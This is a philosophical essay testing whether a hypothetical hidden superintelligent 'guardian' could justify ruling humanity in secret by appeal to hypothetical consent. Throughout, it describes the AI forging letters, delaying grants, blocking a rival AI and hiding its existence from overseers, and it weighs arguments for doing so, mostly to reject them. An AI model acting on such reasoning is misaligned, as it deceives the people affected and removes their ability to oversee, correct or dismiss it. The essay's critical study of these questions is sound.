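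The opposite kind of case is a bigger problem for the guardian. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. He would consent if asked, but that seems to be the wrong fact to rely on. For such cases, Enoch suggests asking what an ideal adviser who knows everything relevant would want for the person as he actually is. The question for the guardian would then be whether people who knew everything relevant would want it to rule their uninformed selves in secret. Someone who would welcome the guardian if it asked could still, knowing everything relevant, not want it to rule in secret.

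Enoch also thinks it is much less troubling to hide a transfusion from the frightened man than from the Christian Scientist. The guardian could argue that most people's dislike of hidden rulers is like a fear of needles, an unpleasant feeling they would be glad to lose. This may be true of some people, but others care deeply about governing themselves or knowing the truth of their situation. For them, the concealment is like hiding a transfusion from the Christian Scientist.

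### The salt at dinner

Enoch thinks consent also matters for a reason unrelated to deep commitments. He describes his daughter holding on to the salt at dinner because she worries about his health. He appreciates her concern, but sometimes he insists that he understands the risk and wants the salt. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy because the decision was his to make, even though salt is hardly central to his life story.

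He therefore distinguishes two values that people usually treat as one and call autonomy. Nonalienation is living in line with your own deep commitments and having other people treat you accordingly. Sovereignty is having the last say over a matter that is yours to decide. This distinction gives the following results in the transfusion cases, with conscious versions of two of the patients added.

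| Patient | Attitude to the transfusion | What makes treatment troubling |
|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, no objection | Would consent | Nothing serious |
| Unconscious, afraid of needles | Would refuse | Nothing serious |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse | Nonalienation |
| Conscious, afraid of needles | Refuses | Sovereignty |
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses | Nonalienation and sovereignty |

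Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy nonalienation, because that value concerns how well the treatment fits the person, but it can't satisfy sovereignty. If the decision is yours and you have made it, it doesn't matter what you would have decided under other conditions. Enoch thinks this is why hypothetical consent can't make sex permissible after someone has said no. He allows that respecting sovereignty sometimes involves a little interpretation, as when an editor corrects an obvious slip in a composer's score. But if the composer insists that it isn't a mistake, changing it doesn't respect her sovereignty.

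In politics, Enoch thinks both values matter but is especially confident about sovereignty, since political freedom is partly about who gets to decide. Suppose two citizens disagree about a policy and one forces it on the other, explaining that it fits the other's deeper commitments and so leaves his freedom intact. Enoch finds this explanation ludicrous. He grants that fitting everyone's deep commitments would count in favour of a political arrangement, but a dictatorship that fit them while giving people no say would still be a dictatorship. He concludes that hypothetical-consent accounts of legitimate political authority are "hopeless".

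Even at its best, the guardian is the dictatorship that Enoch describes. If he is right, premise 2 is false, and the fact that everyone would consent to the guardian does not justify its rule. His conclusion depends on how much sovereignty matters in politics, and he supports his view of that mainly by appealing to intuition. Readers who care only about how well people's lives go will not share that intuition.

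The guardian could also object that people are sovereign only over what is theirs to decide, and that nobody is entitled to decide whether to release a virus. That is surely right about the people planning the pandemics, but the guardian also interferes in matters that do belong to others, such as what a scientist writes to her colleague and which grants an agency pays on time. And if anyone is entitled to decide whether humanity should have such a protector, it is humanity.

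Unlike Enoch's daughter, the guardian doesn't openly refuse anyone's request. But suppose the daughter had secretly filled the salt cellar with a substitute. Her father would use it happily, but he would have even less say over his food than when she openly refused, because he wouldn't know there was anything to insist on.

A subtler guardian might leave every choice to people and only arrange their information so that they choose what suits them. Enoch's *How nudging upsets autonomy* (2024) considers this kind of influence on a smaller scale. A nudge steers someone by changing how her options appear, without removing any of them. Enoch argues that a nudge need not violate either sovereignty (having the last say) or nonalienation (living a life that fits one's commitments), but that it breaks the connection between them. The nudged person's life fits her commitments, but not because she had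 the last say. If the guardian went further and shaped the commitments themselves, it could make almost any rule fit them. In his work on adaptive preferences, Enoch argues that preferences shaped by injustice are less autonomous. Someone who used this argument against the guardian would first have to show that its influence was unjust.

### Authorization that nobody can check or withdraw

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar discusses the power that governments and companies already exercise through AI, for example when they allocate welfare or remove posts from social media. He denies that users' agreement to a company's terms could justify that power, saying that such consent, "like hypothetical consent", is not worth the paper it isn't written on. He makes this joke in passing and doesn't argue against hypothetical consent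 in the paper.

Lazar's argument about secrecy is more substantial. He thinks a right to govern comes from the community's authorization, which has to be public. He imagines a town whose computer system secretly picks 100 residents at random to be litter constables and keeps no record of its choice. When one of them orders you to pick up litter, you can't tell whether she has any authority. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give her authority and failed. The guardian's position is weaker than hers, because the townspeople at least decided to appoint constables.

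Lazar adds that authorization has to be public so that people can know whether it is still current and withdraw it if they want to. If the guardian promised to stand down as soon as it predicted that informed people would no longer consent, it would still be the one deciding when they had changed their minds. Lazar allows that a sufficiently good end could make unauthorized power permissible, provided that no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable. That justification would rest on results and would not need the people's hypothetical consent.

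### When asking would do harm

The guardian's best reply to Enoch comes from his own hospital cases. He says sovereignty no longer seems relevant in the same way once a patient is unconscious. The man who is afraid of needles has a say while he is awake, but if he passes out, the main problem with treating him disappears. Doctors can then ask what the patient would choose. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025) say in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* that most clinical ethicists have asked this question at some point. The guardian could argue that the same applies to people it can't ask without causing a catastrophe.

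An unconscious patient can't decide anything, but the guardian's subjects make decisions all day, including decisions about who should govern them. They could answer if the guardian asked for their consent, but asking would do harm, which is a different reason for not asking than a patient's inability to answer.

Another of Enoch's examples, which he adapts from John Stuart Mill, fits the guardian better. You are about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unstable. A stranger can't warn you because you share no language and an interpreter will take time to arrive, so he holds you back while you protest. Enoch thinks this may be permissible because you would agree if you knew about the bridge. You are fully conscious, and the stranger acts without your consent only because he can't explain the danger in time. The guardian could defend stopping one imminent pandemic in much the same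 way. But the stranger has to explain himself once the interpreter arrives, and you can then decide what to do next, whereas the hidden guardian never explains itself or gives people that choice.

The guardian is also largely responsible for making it impossible to ask people for their consent. A doctor who sedates a patient to avoid hearing her refuse can't then justify the treatment by pointing out that she is unconscious. People building biological weapons are part of the reason the guardian can't ask openly, but that excuses only the secrecy needed to stop them. If the guardian needs to hide only its methods, it could still ask people whether they want a protector at all.

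A guardian that hides to preserve people's feeling of control can't claim that it was unable to ask them, because it chose an aim that it can achieve only by not asking. Its subjects would get their say back only if it decided to tell them, whereas an unconscious patient gets hers back when she wakes up.

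## Whether a duty to consent, or good results, can stand in for consent

If Enoch is right, the fact that people would consent to the guardian's rule does not give it a right to rule. But they would consent for reasons, such as not wanting to die in a pandemic, and the Transitivity Argument suggested that any justification comes entirely from those reasons. The guardian could therefore stop predicting people's answers and appeal to the reasons directly. It might argue that people have a duty to accept its rule, that they do better with its guidance, or that it saves lives.

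### Refusals that do not count

Estlund develops the argument from duty in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* (2005). He starts from the traditional view that nobody has authority over an adult who hasn't consented to it. People who hold this view agree that consent is sometimes void, for instance when someone gave it under duress or badly misunderstood what she was agreeing to. If you lend your car to someone without knowing that he has no driving licence, your consent is arguably void. Yet on the traditional view a refusal is always valid, whatever the reason for it. Estlund asks why only consent should have to meet standards.

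One answer is that the standards exist to make sure consent expresses the person's will, and a refusal usually does express it. Estlund replies that most consent theorists also reject some sincere consent, since they think nobody can make himself a slave, however much he wants to. If moral considerations can void sincere consent, perhaps they can also void a sincere refusal. On the resulting theory, which Estlund calls normative consent, if it would be wrong for you to refuse someone's authority, you are under that authority just as if you had accepted it.

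Estlund's main example takes place after a plane crash. A flight attendant trying to help the injured tells a passenger called Joe, "You! I need you to do as I say!" Joe refuses. On the traditional view, his refusal means she has no authority over him. As Estlund puts it, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable". Estlund finds this implausible. He thinks Joe's refusal is wrong and therefore void, so Joe has to obey her.

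Estlund thinks the attendant can have authority over Joe even when she makes a mistake, which someone could deny while accepting that Joe has to help. In his example, she sends Joe for bandages when he correctly thinks it would be wiser to find fresh water first. Estlund thinks Joe should fetch the bandages because she is in charge, unless the stakes are especially high. Since Joe has this duty even though she is mistaken, it must come partly from her command and not only from the needs of the injured.

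The title of Gopal Sreenivasan's criticism of this theory, "Oh, But You Should Have", suggests the worry that someone who should have agreed to something still hasn't agreed to it. William Edmundson gives the example of a wealthy person who refuses to give a $5 note to a destitute person who asks for it to buy food. If the refusal is very wrong, and wrongful refusals are void, it looks as though the wealthy person has given the money away. Estlund (2011), in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*, answers that the example isn't about a duty to obey anyone, and that his theory doesn't imply that the money has changed hands. Edmundson (2011) concludes more generally that consent theories can't claim enough of the virtues of ordinary consent to establish political obligation.

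Estlund accepts that many wrongful refusals keep their force. If a friend has often lent you his car, it may be wrong to refuse him yours for a trip to the cinema, but he still may not take it. A refusal of sex is decisive even when it is made out of spite. Estlund suggests that these cases differ from Joe's because ignoring the refusal would let someone interfere with another person's body or property. Joe's void refusal gives him a duty to obey, but it doesn't permit anyone to do anything to him. Estlund says it doesn't even permit the attendant to issue commands.

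This limits what the guardian could gain from the theory. Normative consent offers a duty to obey, which the guardian can hardly use, and Estlund does not extend the theory to the interference that the guardian has to justify. In *Normative Consent and Authority* (2017), he admits that he has no deeper explanation of why people should be better protected against interference than against duties, when a duty to pay taxes can burden them far more than a gentle touch. Until someone supplies one, the guardian could hope that normative consent will be extended to interference.

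Another of Estlund's examples gives it some support. Your dog is in your neighbour's yard, and the neighbour won't let you in, just to frustrate you. If the dog is safe and will soon come out, you may well have to respect the neighbour's refusal, even though it is wrong. Estlund leaves open whether you may go in if the dog will die without you. Most people would surely go in, and would do so even more quickly if human lives were at risk. But their justification would be the emergency, and it wouldn't give them a right to use the yard afterwards.

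### When the ruler makes sure that nobody is asked

Joe refused, but nobody has ever asked the guardian's subjects to consent. Estlund calls this the opportunity objection. He replies that if it would be wrong for Jodi to refuse some authority, her refusal would be void, and she would be under the authority whatever she said. It therefore can't matter that nobody asked her. Estlund uses this argument to explain how citizens of a competent democracy can have a duty to obey it, though hardly any of them ever had a chance to consent.

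The reply works if refusing would be wrong, which is much harder to show for the guardian than for the flight attendant. Joe can see the wreckage and the injured, he knows who is asking for his help, and her authority over him will end when the rescuers arrive. The guardian's power over people would be open-ended, and it would keep deceiving them. Even if people would be wrong to refuse all protection from pandemics, they wouldn't be wrong to refuse those terms and ask for a protector that announced itself and served for five years.

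Asking can also affect whether a refusal is void. Estlund imagines a roommate who never lets you play the stereo. She is entitled to refuse sometimes, so you should ask, but if she always refuses, her refusals eventually stop counting. If you never asked, you couldn't complain that she had refused too often. People may similarly be entitled to refuse some protectors and some methods of protection, though not all. The guardian has never given them a chance to refuse, so it can't accuse them of abusing that right.

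The guardian also helped create the circumstances that might make refusal wrong. If people would be wrong to send it away because they would now be helpless without it, they are helpless partly because it blocked a rival AI and kept them from learning of the danger and building their own defences.

Even a sound argument that people should accept the guardian now might not justify its rule for long. In a separate part of his theory, Estlund holds that a political justification has to allow for reasonable changes of mind. He sees no good reason to hold middle-aged citizens to a justification they accepted at college.

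### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz treats authority as a service, rather than asking what people would or should consent to. Its function is to mediate "between people and the right reasons that apply to them", as Himma quotes him in *Just 'cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*. Under Raz's normal justification thesis, one person has authority over another if the second would better comply with the reasons that already apply to her by following the first person's directives than by relying on her own judgement. For example, a patient who wants to get well will usually do better by taking the dose the pharmacist tells her to take than by working it out herself.

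Raz adds an independence condition, which limits authority to matters where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself. Drug doses pass this test, but the choice of a husband probably doesn't, even if a matchmaker would choose better. Preventing pandemics surely passes too. It is much less clear that a scientist's choice of career or what she says to her colleagues would pass, and the guardian interferes with both.

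On these two conditions alone, the guardian might have authority over much of life. But in 2006 Raz restated his theory and argued that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. An authority helps people by giving them directives, and they can't follow directives reliably unless they can form reliable beliefs about who has authority and what it has told them to do. Raz doesn't require everyone to have checked whether an authority is legitimate, but the guardian has made sure that people couldn't find out by checking.

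Rost doubts that people could assess a superintelligence's record even if it ruled openly. They would have to compare what happened under its directives with what would have happened otherwise. But a sufficiently capable system changes so much that this comparison becomes extremely difficult, and it can also influence the measures by which people judge it. Under the hidden guardian, people don't even know there is a record to assess. Its greatest successes were preventing two pandemics that nobody knows were coming.

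Most of what the guardian does probably also does not count as exercising authority. For both Raz and Estlund, authority works through directives that give people reasons to act. Suppose one person tells a driver to turn left and another secretly moves the road signs. Both may get her home sooner, but only the first has told her to do anything, while the second has used the driver's own judgement to move her about. When the guardian delays a grant, it changes what the researcher can do without giving her a reason to do anything.

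The guardian might say that it governs by rules, even if it never publishes them. Kolt (2026) argues in *Superintelligence and Law* that if AI systems made rules that adapt in real time, those rules would lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and so would amount to arbitrary power. The guardian's rules may be more stable, but nobody can read them, so a researcher whose grant is late can't find out whether the guardian treated her as it treats everyone else.

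### Knowing better and being in charge

Himma mentions that one might read Raz's thesis both as a principle of practical rationality and as a principle of moral legitimacy. On the first reading, the thesis sets conditions for when it makes sense to follow someone's directives, and a very capable AI could easily meet them. The guardian needs the second reading, on which meeting those conditions also gives it a right to rule. If its only argument for that reading is that it knows better, it commits what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy.

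In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund holds this view without denying that some political decisions are better than others, or that some people know better which ones are. Doctors know far more about medicine than their patients, yet in his view their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. He also thinks that even if the pope had direct access to God's will, it wouldn't follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

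According to Estlund, the experts lack a justification that everyone with a reasonable point of view could accept. He doesn't count every objection, since it would be absurd to let Nazis veto a justification that everyone else accepts. But he thinks people can reasonably doubt almost any claim that a particular group is wise enough to rule. In *Reply to Commentators* (2009), he applies this to giving educated people extra votes. College graduates in the United States were once overwhelmingly white, male, wealthy and Christian, so someone could reasonably suspect that the group's narrowness harmed its judgement as much as education improved it.

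This requirement is important to Estlund's defence of democracy. Hall argues that if normative consent could establish authority, it would bind people to procedures that find good answers, whether or not those procedures were democratic. An extremely capable guardian could use this argument to support its own rule. It could add that its abilities, unlike a graduate's, might be so obvious that nobody could reasonably deny them. That might be true if it displayed them, but while it stays hidden, it offers no justification that anyone could accept or reject.

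Other philosophers reject rule by experts without relying on such doubts. Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* discusses the view that democratic laws can bind people because everyone had an equal say in making them, whether or not they are the best laws. On that view, the guardian can't have this kind of authority however well it decides, because people have no say in its decisions.

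Rost's 2026 paper considers a much more modest arrangement than the guardian's. A superintelligence openly holds a limited role under a constitution, and human institutions can override or dissolve it and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He still concludes that the arrangement fails four of his six tests. Citizens may be unable to follow the system's reasons or control its power, its remit tends to grow, and everyone depends on a single system that might fail. He thinks better institutions might solve the last two problems but the first two need new political theory.

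According to Rost, the underlying problem is that theories of government assume rulers and subjects have roughly comparable minds. A central bank may be hard to understand, but legislators can still question its governors, judge its results and replace its leaders. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. When a ruler is far more capable than its overseers, the checks weaken together because they all depend on people being able to judge what the ruler is doing. The hidden guardian makes this worse by leaving itself no overseers.

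Rost admits that his tests come from democratic and republican theory, so a critic could object that he has assumed the answer. He also says that judging a superintelligence by its results is the strongest case for letting it govern. The guardian's defenders can reasonably ask why anyone should care about the tests if passing them would lead to millions of deaths.

### One rescue and a lifetime of rule

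Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, would say that delaying a grant was right if it was the only way to prevent one of the two pandemics. Many people who aren't consequentialists would agree, since the harm to the researcher is tiny compared with the deaths prevented. Enoch, who calls hypothetical-consent accounts of political authority hopeless, tentatively endorses a consequentialist approach to democracy, according to Estlund. So someone can reject the guardian's appeal to consent and still take its results seriously.

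Like Simmons's defence of individual acts, this defence of the rescue doesn't need a claim to authority. Estlund discusses a drowning swimmer who shouts at people on the shore to get in and help. They should help if they safely can, but they would have the same duty if he had only shouted that he was drowning, because the duty comes from his need rather than his command. Maring (2022), in *Occam's Razor and Non-Voluntarist Accounts of Political Authority*, argues that because belief in authority is controversial, we shouldn't posit authority where we don't need it. By that standard, the guardian's best deeds are poor evidence that it has authority, since we can explain why they were right without it.

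Some philosophers try to derive authority from emergencies. On what Estlund calls urgent task theory, which Weck discusses in *Two Moral Task Accounts*, some tasks are so important that people have a natural duty to obey whoever is well placed to accomplish them if obeyed. Estlund objects that importance isn't enough. If a certain religion were true, a temple to its god might have enormous value, but its followers would have no authority to order everyone else to help build it. People have a much stronger reason to help save lives than to help build a temple. But the guardian prevented both pandemics without anyone's obedience, so the theory does little to justify its rule.

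A consequentialist could say that the guardian has a right to rule if, and only if, its rule has the best results. This position is consistent, but it makes people's consent irrelevant except as it affects results. Preventing two pandemics shows that the guardian's rule was better than doing nothing. To justify permanent secret rule, its results would also have to be better than those of a guardian that announced itself, one that hid only while it dealt with an emergency, and one that handed its evidence to a public health agency.

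As Rost describes it, a Roman dictator held full power in an emergency for at most six months, and only to preserve the existing constitution. Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost thinks the arrangement worked because a dictator's advantage over other people was limited and they could hold him to his word. He expects a superintelligence's powers to grow in a crisis, because its success would make people likely to approve when it exceeded its mandate. A hidden guardian doesn't need their approval to continue ruling.

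The guardian can reply that a pandemic could start at any time, so it has to stay on duty, just as a lifeguard watches the water all day and doesn't resign after each rescue. This is a good reason to have a permanent lookout. But unlike a hidden guardian, the lifeguard is visible to swimmers, and the council that hired her can order her to stop if she starts prying into their private lives. The need for a lookout also doesn't show that the lookout alone should decide what counts as an emergency, or which other parts of life it may control to prevent one.

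Suppose the guardian had stopped the first pandemic in secret and, once the danger was over, told people that it existed and what it had done. The secrecy would have lasted only as long as the rescue required. People could then have decided whether it should watch for a second pandemic, and what it would be allowed to do if it found one.

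## Whose consent is imagined, and how it would be worked out

A guardian that stays hidden has to work out what people would say if asked whether they wanted it to stay, whereas one that announced itself after the first pandemic could ask them. The hidden guardian therefore needs premise 1, that people would consent if they had the relevant information. It isn't clear what this premise means, though the objections so far mostly take it as true.

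The researcher whose grant the guardian delayed would probably approve of the delay if she learned that it had stopped a pandemic. She might change her mind on hearing that the guardian also writes to her in her colleagues' names. She would then prefer a protector that announces itself, until someone told her that such a protector would have missed the second pandemic. Her answer keeps changing, even though at every stage she knows more than she does now.

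"They would consent" has no definite meaning until someone settles what the imagined people know, how far to correct their reasoning and desires, what alternatives they have, and how many must agree. Philosophers call changes to people's knowledge, reasoning or desires idealization. How far idealization may go depends partly on why actual consent matters, a question Enoch raises. If consent matters because a person's own attitudes should count, we have a good reason to correct her factual mistakes, but not to give her better attitudes.

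### What rational people would insure against

The bridge example that Enoch adapted comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thinks an official who sees a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, and has no time to warn him, may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". Mill idealizes the man very little, adding one fact he lacks and leaving his desires unchanged. If the bridge were only risky, Mill would have the official warn the man and let him decide whether to cross.

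Mill applied this limit to people who endanger only themselves. He allowed force to prevent harm to others, so he could accept stopping someone planning to start a pandemic. The guardian is paternalistic when it acts for the good of the people it interferes with, for instance when it hides to preserve their feeling of control.

In *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin tries to determine when paternalistic interference is justified by asking which restrictions fully rational people would accept as "social insurance policies" against their own ignorance and weakness. He admits that he doesn't fasten his own seat belt, although he assesses the risk much as everyone else does. Making him wear it would only help him act on his own preferences. It is harder to justify forcing a man to wear one if he knows the risk but thinks the inconvenience outweighs it. Dworkin is inclined to call this man irrational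 too, but he warns that a dispute about what rational people would accept may really be a dispute about values.

Protection from pandemics looks like an excellent use of the insurance Dworkin has in mind. People need to be alive and healthy whatever else they want, and he thinks insurance makes most sense against serious and irreversible dangers. But he also describes the agreement as a "more-or-less blank check" that needs carefully defined limits. The authorities must prove that the danger is real and use the least restrictive way of preventing it, even if it is expensive or inconvenient. He was thinking of elected representatives, whom voters can question and replace. People ruled by a hidden guardian can't see the terms of the agreement and are never told that it exists.

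The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that preventing people from harming themselves is never a good reason for a criminal prohibition if their choice is voluntary enough, and always a good reason if it isn't, as Richard Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. Philosophers call this position soft paternalism, while hard paternalists would sometimes override even a voluntary, informed choice. A soft paternalist could stop the man at the bridge and tell him about the danger, but would have to let him cross if he still wanted to.

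The guardian might call itself a soft paternalist, since its subjects make their choices without knowing the facts. However, it is responsible for much of their ignorance, whereas the soft paternalist at the bridge tells the man what he doesn't know. If deceiving people made their choices less voluntary and so gave the deceiver more right to interfere, a ruler could extend its powers by lying.

### Advisers who know everything

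Fully informed people can't consent to their own ignorance in any straightforward way, because they are no longer ignorant. crazy88 and a co-author describe a simpler version of this problem in a LessWrong post. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her wouldn't bother, since she would already know. Several philosophers therefore treat the informed version as an adviser to the actual person. In 1986 Peter Railton argued that a person's good is what he would want his actual self to want if he were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without error. Enoch suggested the same kind of adviser, and the argument for the guardian needs one too.

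Norlin (1995) reviews an article in which Connie Rosati raises two objections to such theories. The first is that a person may not care what her adviser wants. Suppose she lacks empathy and hurts her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her adviser has to feel what the friends feel in order to understand the situation fully, and so wants her to stop. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order the chocolate pie.

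Rosati's other objection is that the adviser may be impossible. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness changes what a person is able to appreciate, unlike choosing a flavour of ice cream. An adviser who fully appreciated both lives would have to be so adaptable that she would have no personality of her own with which to prefer either. Norlin replies that Rosati doesn't prove this, and that her objections apply only to advisers who know everything about the options. An adviser who knew only what the person herself is capable of knowing might escape them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, suggests another repair, which is to count a person's ideals about who she wants to be among the things that already motivate her.

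David Sobel's worry, which crazy88 and the co-author discuss, is more serious for the guardian. An ideal adviser might find ordinary life so limited that she judged her actual self better off dead. Similarly, an adviser whose abilities approached the guardian's might think ordinary people too limited to be told who rules them. The guardian would then have its consent, but from someone who sees people much as it does. A modest idealization would give people facts they could understand and leave their commitments alone. Their answer would then be more clearly their own, but they would be less likely to consent.

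### An AI that works out what humanity wants

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) applied this kind of idealization to all of humanity. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should first work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had matured together, and then act where those wishes agree. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's terms Fred's "volition" is for box B.

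Yudkowsky names three difficulties with extrapolating more complex wishes. A person's volition has "spread" if it is unpredictable and "muddle" if it contradicts itself. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education first, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks a human helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and enjoy running other people's lives. He thinks AIs need different precautions, such as failing visibly and safely if humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate.

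Parts of this essay could be used to support a hidden guardian. Yudkowsky guesses that an AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophy. He wants one that will "shut up and help". But an AI can keep its reasoning private without hiding that it exists, and Yudkowsky would prefer it to work through a few rules that everyone can learn. He also says that the AI would have "no moral authority" and that he wouldn't have to change his opinions if it disagreed with him. On this view, even a perfect extrapolation would not be an order from humanity.

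Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a neutral way to extrapolate a person's values. In *On the limits of idealized values*, he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with complex patterns of light for reasons he can't explain to the real Carlsmith. Carlsmith would rather have a world of happy puppies, and he can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or just become alien. He concludes that hypothetical selves have no authority over his values unless he chooses to give it to them, and the guardian's subjects have never made that choice.

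In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further than Yudkowsky in giving power to AIs, arguing that they should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. If there are no moral facts for them to discover, they should decide like a parliament in which each moral theory has as many seats as ideally reflective humans would give it. This is close to the guardian's appeal to imagined opinion. But Bentham's Bulldog wants people to gather strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, and to try them on less important decisions, before handing over control. People can't do either with an AI they don't know about.

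### Why informed people might choose ignorance

The best case for the guardian combines the insurance policy with the adviser. In this version, all 8 billion people know everything relevant for one afternoon, including what the guardian did to their own letters, and must decide how it should treat them after they forget it all that evening. They learn that if the guardian announced itself, weapon builders would change their methods, governments would fight to control it, and many other people would stop working on problems it could solve for them. They also learn that if it stays hidden, they will run nearly all of their own affairs, probably with more energy. In deciding, they weigh some delayed grants and false letters against two pandemics.

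The people whose consent is imagined might well vote to forget about the guardian. They wouldn't need to be exceptionally good or intelligent to do so, and even those who care about governing themselves might think a hidden guardian would leave them more to govern. This kind of idealization is fairly modest, since nobody would have to change a deep commitment.

Whether people would consent depends heavily on the alternatives. If the only other choice is to have no protection, most people would probably choose the hidden guardian. But people who knew everything would surely suggest other options. They might let a hundred people remember, require the guardian to reveal itself every ten years, or forbid it to forge letters. A guardian that can prevent pandemics in secret could probably make at least one of these work. If one did work, Gerald Dworkin's rule about the least restrictive alternative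 would require it, even if it involved considerable expense or inconvenience.

The vote also has to be about the right question, which is whether people would consent to being ruled without being asked. If you take a book from Pallikkathayil's absent colleague, having correctly predicted that he would agree to lend it, he can still complain that he was willing to lend it and you didn't let him. Similarly, someone who would accept a guardian that openly asked for her consent might accept it partly because it asked.

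Some people would rather a colleague took the book than bothered them about it. The guardian needs its subjects to feel the same way about being governed. It can't infer that they would rather not be asked just because they would say yes if it asked. Presumably fewer people would agree to the protection if they also had to agree to never being asked.

### Counting the people who would refuse

Suppose 80% of the world's 8 billion people would agree to the whole arrangement and the other 1.6 billion would refuse. Suppose also that the guardian predicts each person's answer, and is right about 95% of those who would consent and 95% of those who would refuse. These percentages are invented to illustrate what the guardian would have to justify.

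| | Guardian predicts consent | Guardian predicts refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would consent | 6.08 billion | 320 million | 6.4 billion |
| Would refuse | 80 million | 1.52 billion | 1.6 billion |
| Total | 6.16 billion | 1.84 billion | 8 billion |

The guardian would count 80 million refusers as consenting. Its overall estimate would still be close, at 77% consenting when the true figure is 80%. Yudkowsky expects predictions about humanity to be more reliable than predictions about individuals, and imagines an AI that is 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something. But for Simmons, a ruler has to be legitimate towards each particular person, so even with a good estimate of the total, the guardian has no right to rule the researcher unless it predicts her consent correctly.

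Even with perfect predictions, the guardian would rule 1.6 billion people while knowing that every one of them would refuse consent. A doctor who predicts that an unconscious patient would refuse a transfusion can withhold it and still treat the next patient, but the guardian can't exempt anyone from worldwide rule. It could stop altering refusers' letters, which would be a real concession, but it would still decide which research goes ahead and which AIs survive in the world they live in. People building biological weapons would presumably refuse too, and the guardian could not reasonably exempt them.

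The guardian could say that it needs only a majority's consent. Requiring unanimity would let one person deprive everyone else of protection, and no existing government could meet that standard. Yudkowsky makes a similar point when he asks a critic, who fears that an extrapolated majority would override people's rights, whether he would want to be governed by a small minority's view of rights that he didn't share. The 6.4 billion people who want protection could fairly ask the refusers the same question.

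Still, an imagined majority lacks much of what makes a real one acceptable to the losers. Locke thought a majority could bind the rest because everyone had first agreed to form one community. Even without that agreement, people who lose a real vote can argue beforehand and try to reverse the result later. People who would refuse the guardian get no chance to persuade anyone, and some of the 6.4 billion might have changed their minds after listening to them.

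Counting supporters also leaves out how much people care. Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. He also wanted more agreement for steering people towards a particular future than for preventing something. Under these rules, the guardian would need less support to stop a pandemic than to guide people's careers, and its 80% support might not be enough to guide careers if the people who refused cared much more. But Yudkowsky already had doubts about the rules when he published them, fearing that requiring so much agreement would make it too hard for humanity to correct the programmers' first attempt.

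He also accepts that an extrapolated majority of 80% might selfishly vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to prevent this by writing a bill of rights into the AI, because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality on everyone. He instead considers a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who looks at the predicted outcome before the AI starts and can only approve it or stop it.

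### A judge in its own case

The hidden guardian has no Last Judge. It decides what the imagined people know, which of their desires to correct, what alternatives to offer them and how large a majority it needs. It then predicts and counts their votes, and stays in power if the majority is large enough.

Even if the guardian does all this honestly, it has no good way to check that its predictions are 95% accurate. It might have an excellent record of predicting elections and marriages, but learning that a machine secretly rules the world is not much like either. Like Pozen's officials, it couldn't test its predictions without giving up some of its secrecy. It could tell a few thousand people in confidence, but then it would have to trust those who objected to keep the secret, or silence them.

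Yudkowsky says he wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. Under the guardian, Fred doesn't protest, but only because he doesn't know there is anything to protest.

Yudkowsky also says that if people advise him to put them in charge of the world, he will delete their names from the advice before he reads it. With its name deleted, the guardian's advice is that an AI may rule the world in secret if it predicts that informed people would consent. The guardian blocked the rival AI even though the rival could have given the same advice, using its own predictions and its own view of which desires need correcting.

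## Evidence on whether people prefer not to know

If all 8 billion people learned about the guardian, a majority might then vote to forget it. Nobody can hold that vote, but psychologists have asked thousands of people whether they would want to know other unwelcome things, and for more than thirty years families have been deciding whether to take a test for an incurable disease. Many people choose not to know, often for sensible reasons, so the guardian's defenders aren't relying on an odd preference. It is less clear whether people who don't want to know when they will die would also prefer not to know who rules them.

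### Death, divorce and Christmas presents

In *Cassandra's Regret* (2017), the psychologists Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero report face-to-face interviews with 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain, in samples matched to each country's population. The interviewers asked about five unhappy events and five happier or neutral ones. The Germans answered as follows.

| Would you want to know... | Share saying no |
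|---|---|
| when your partner will die? | 89.5% |
| what your partner will die of? | 90.4% |
| when you will die? | 87.7% |
| what you will die of? | 87.3% |
| whether your new marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5% |
| the result of a recorded football match you are watching? | 76.9% |
| what you are getting for Christmas? | 59.6% |
| whether there is life after death? | 56.9% |
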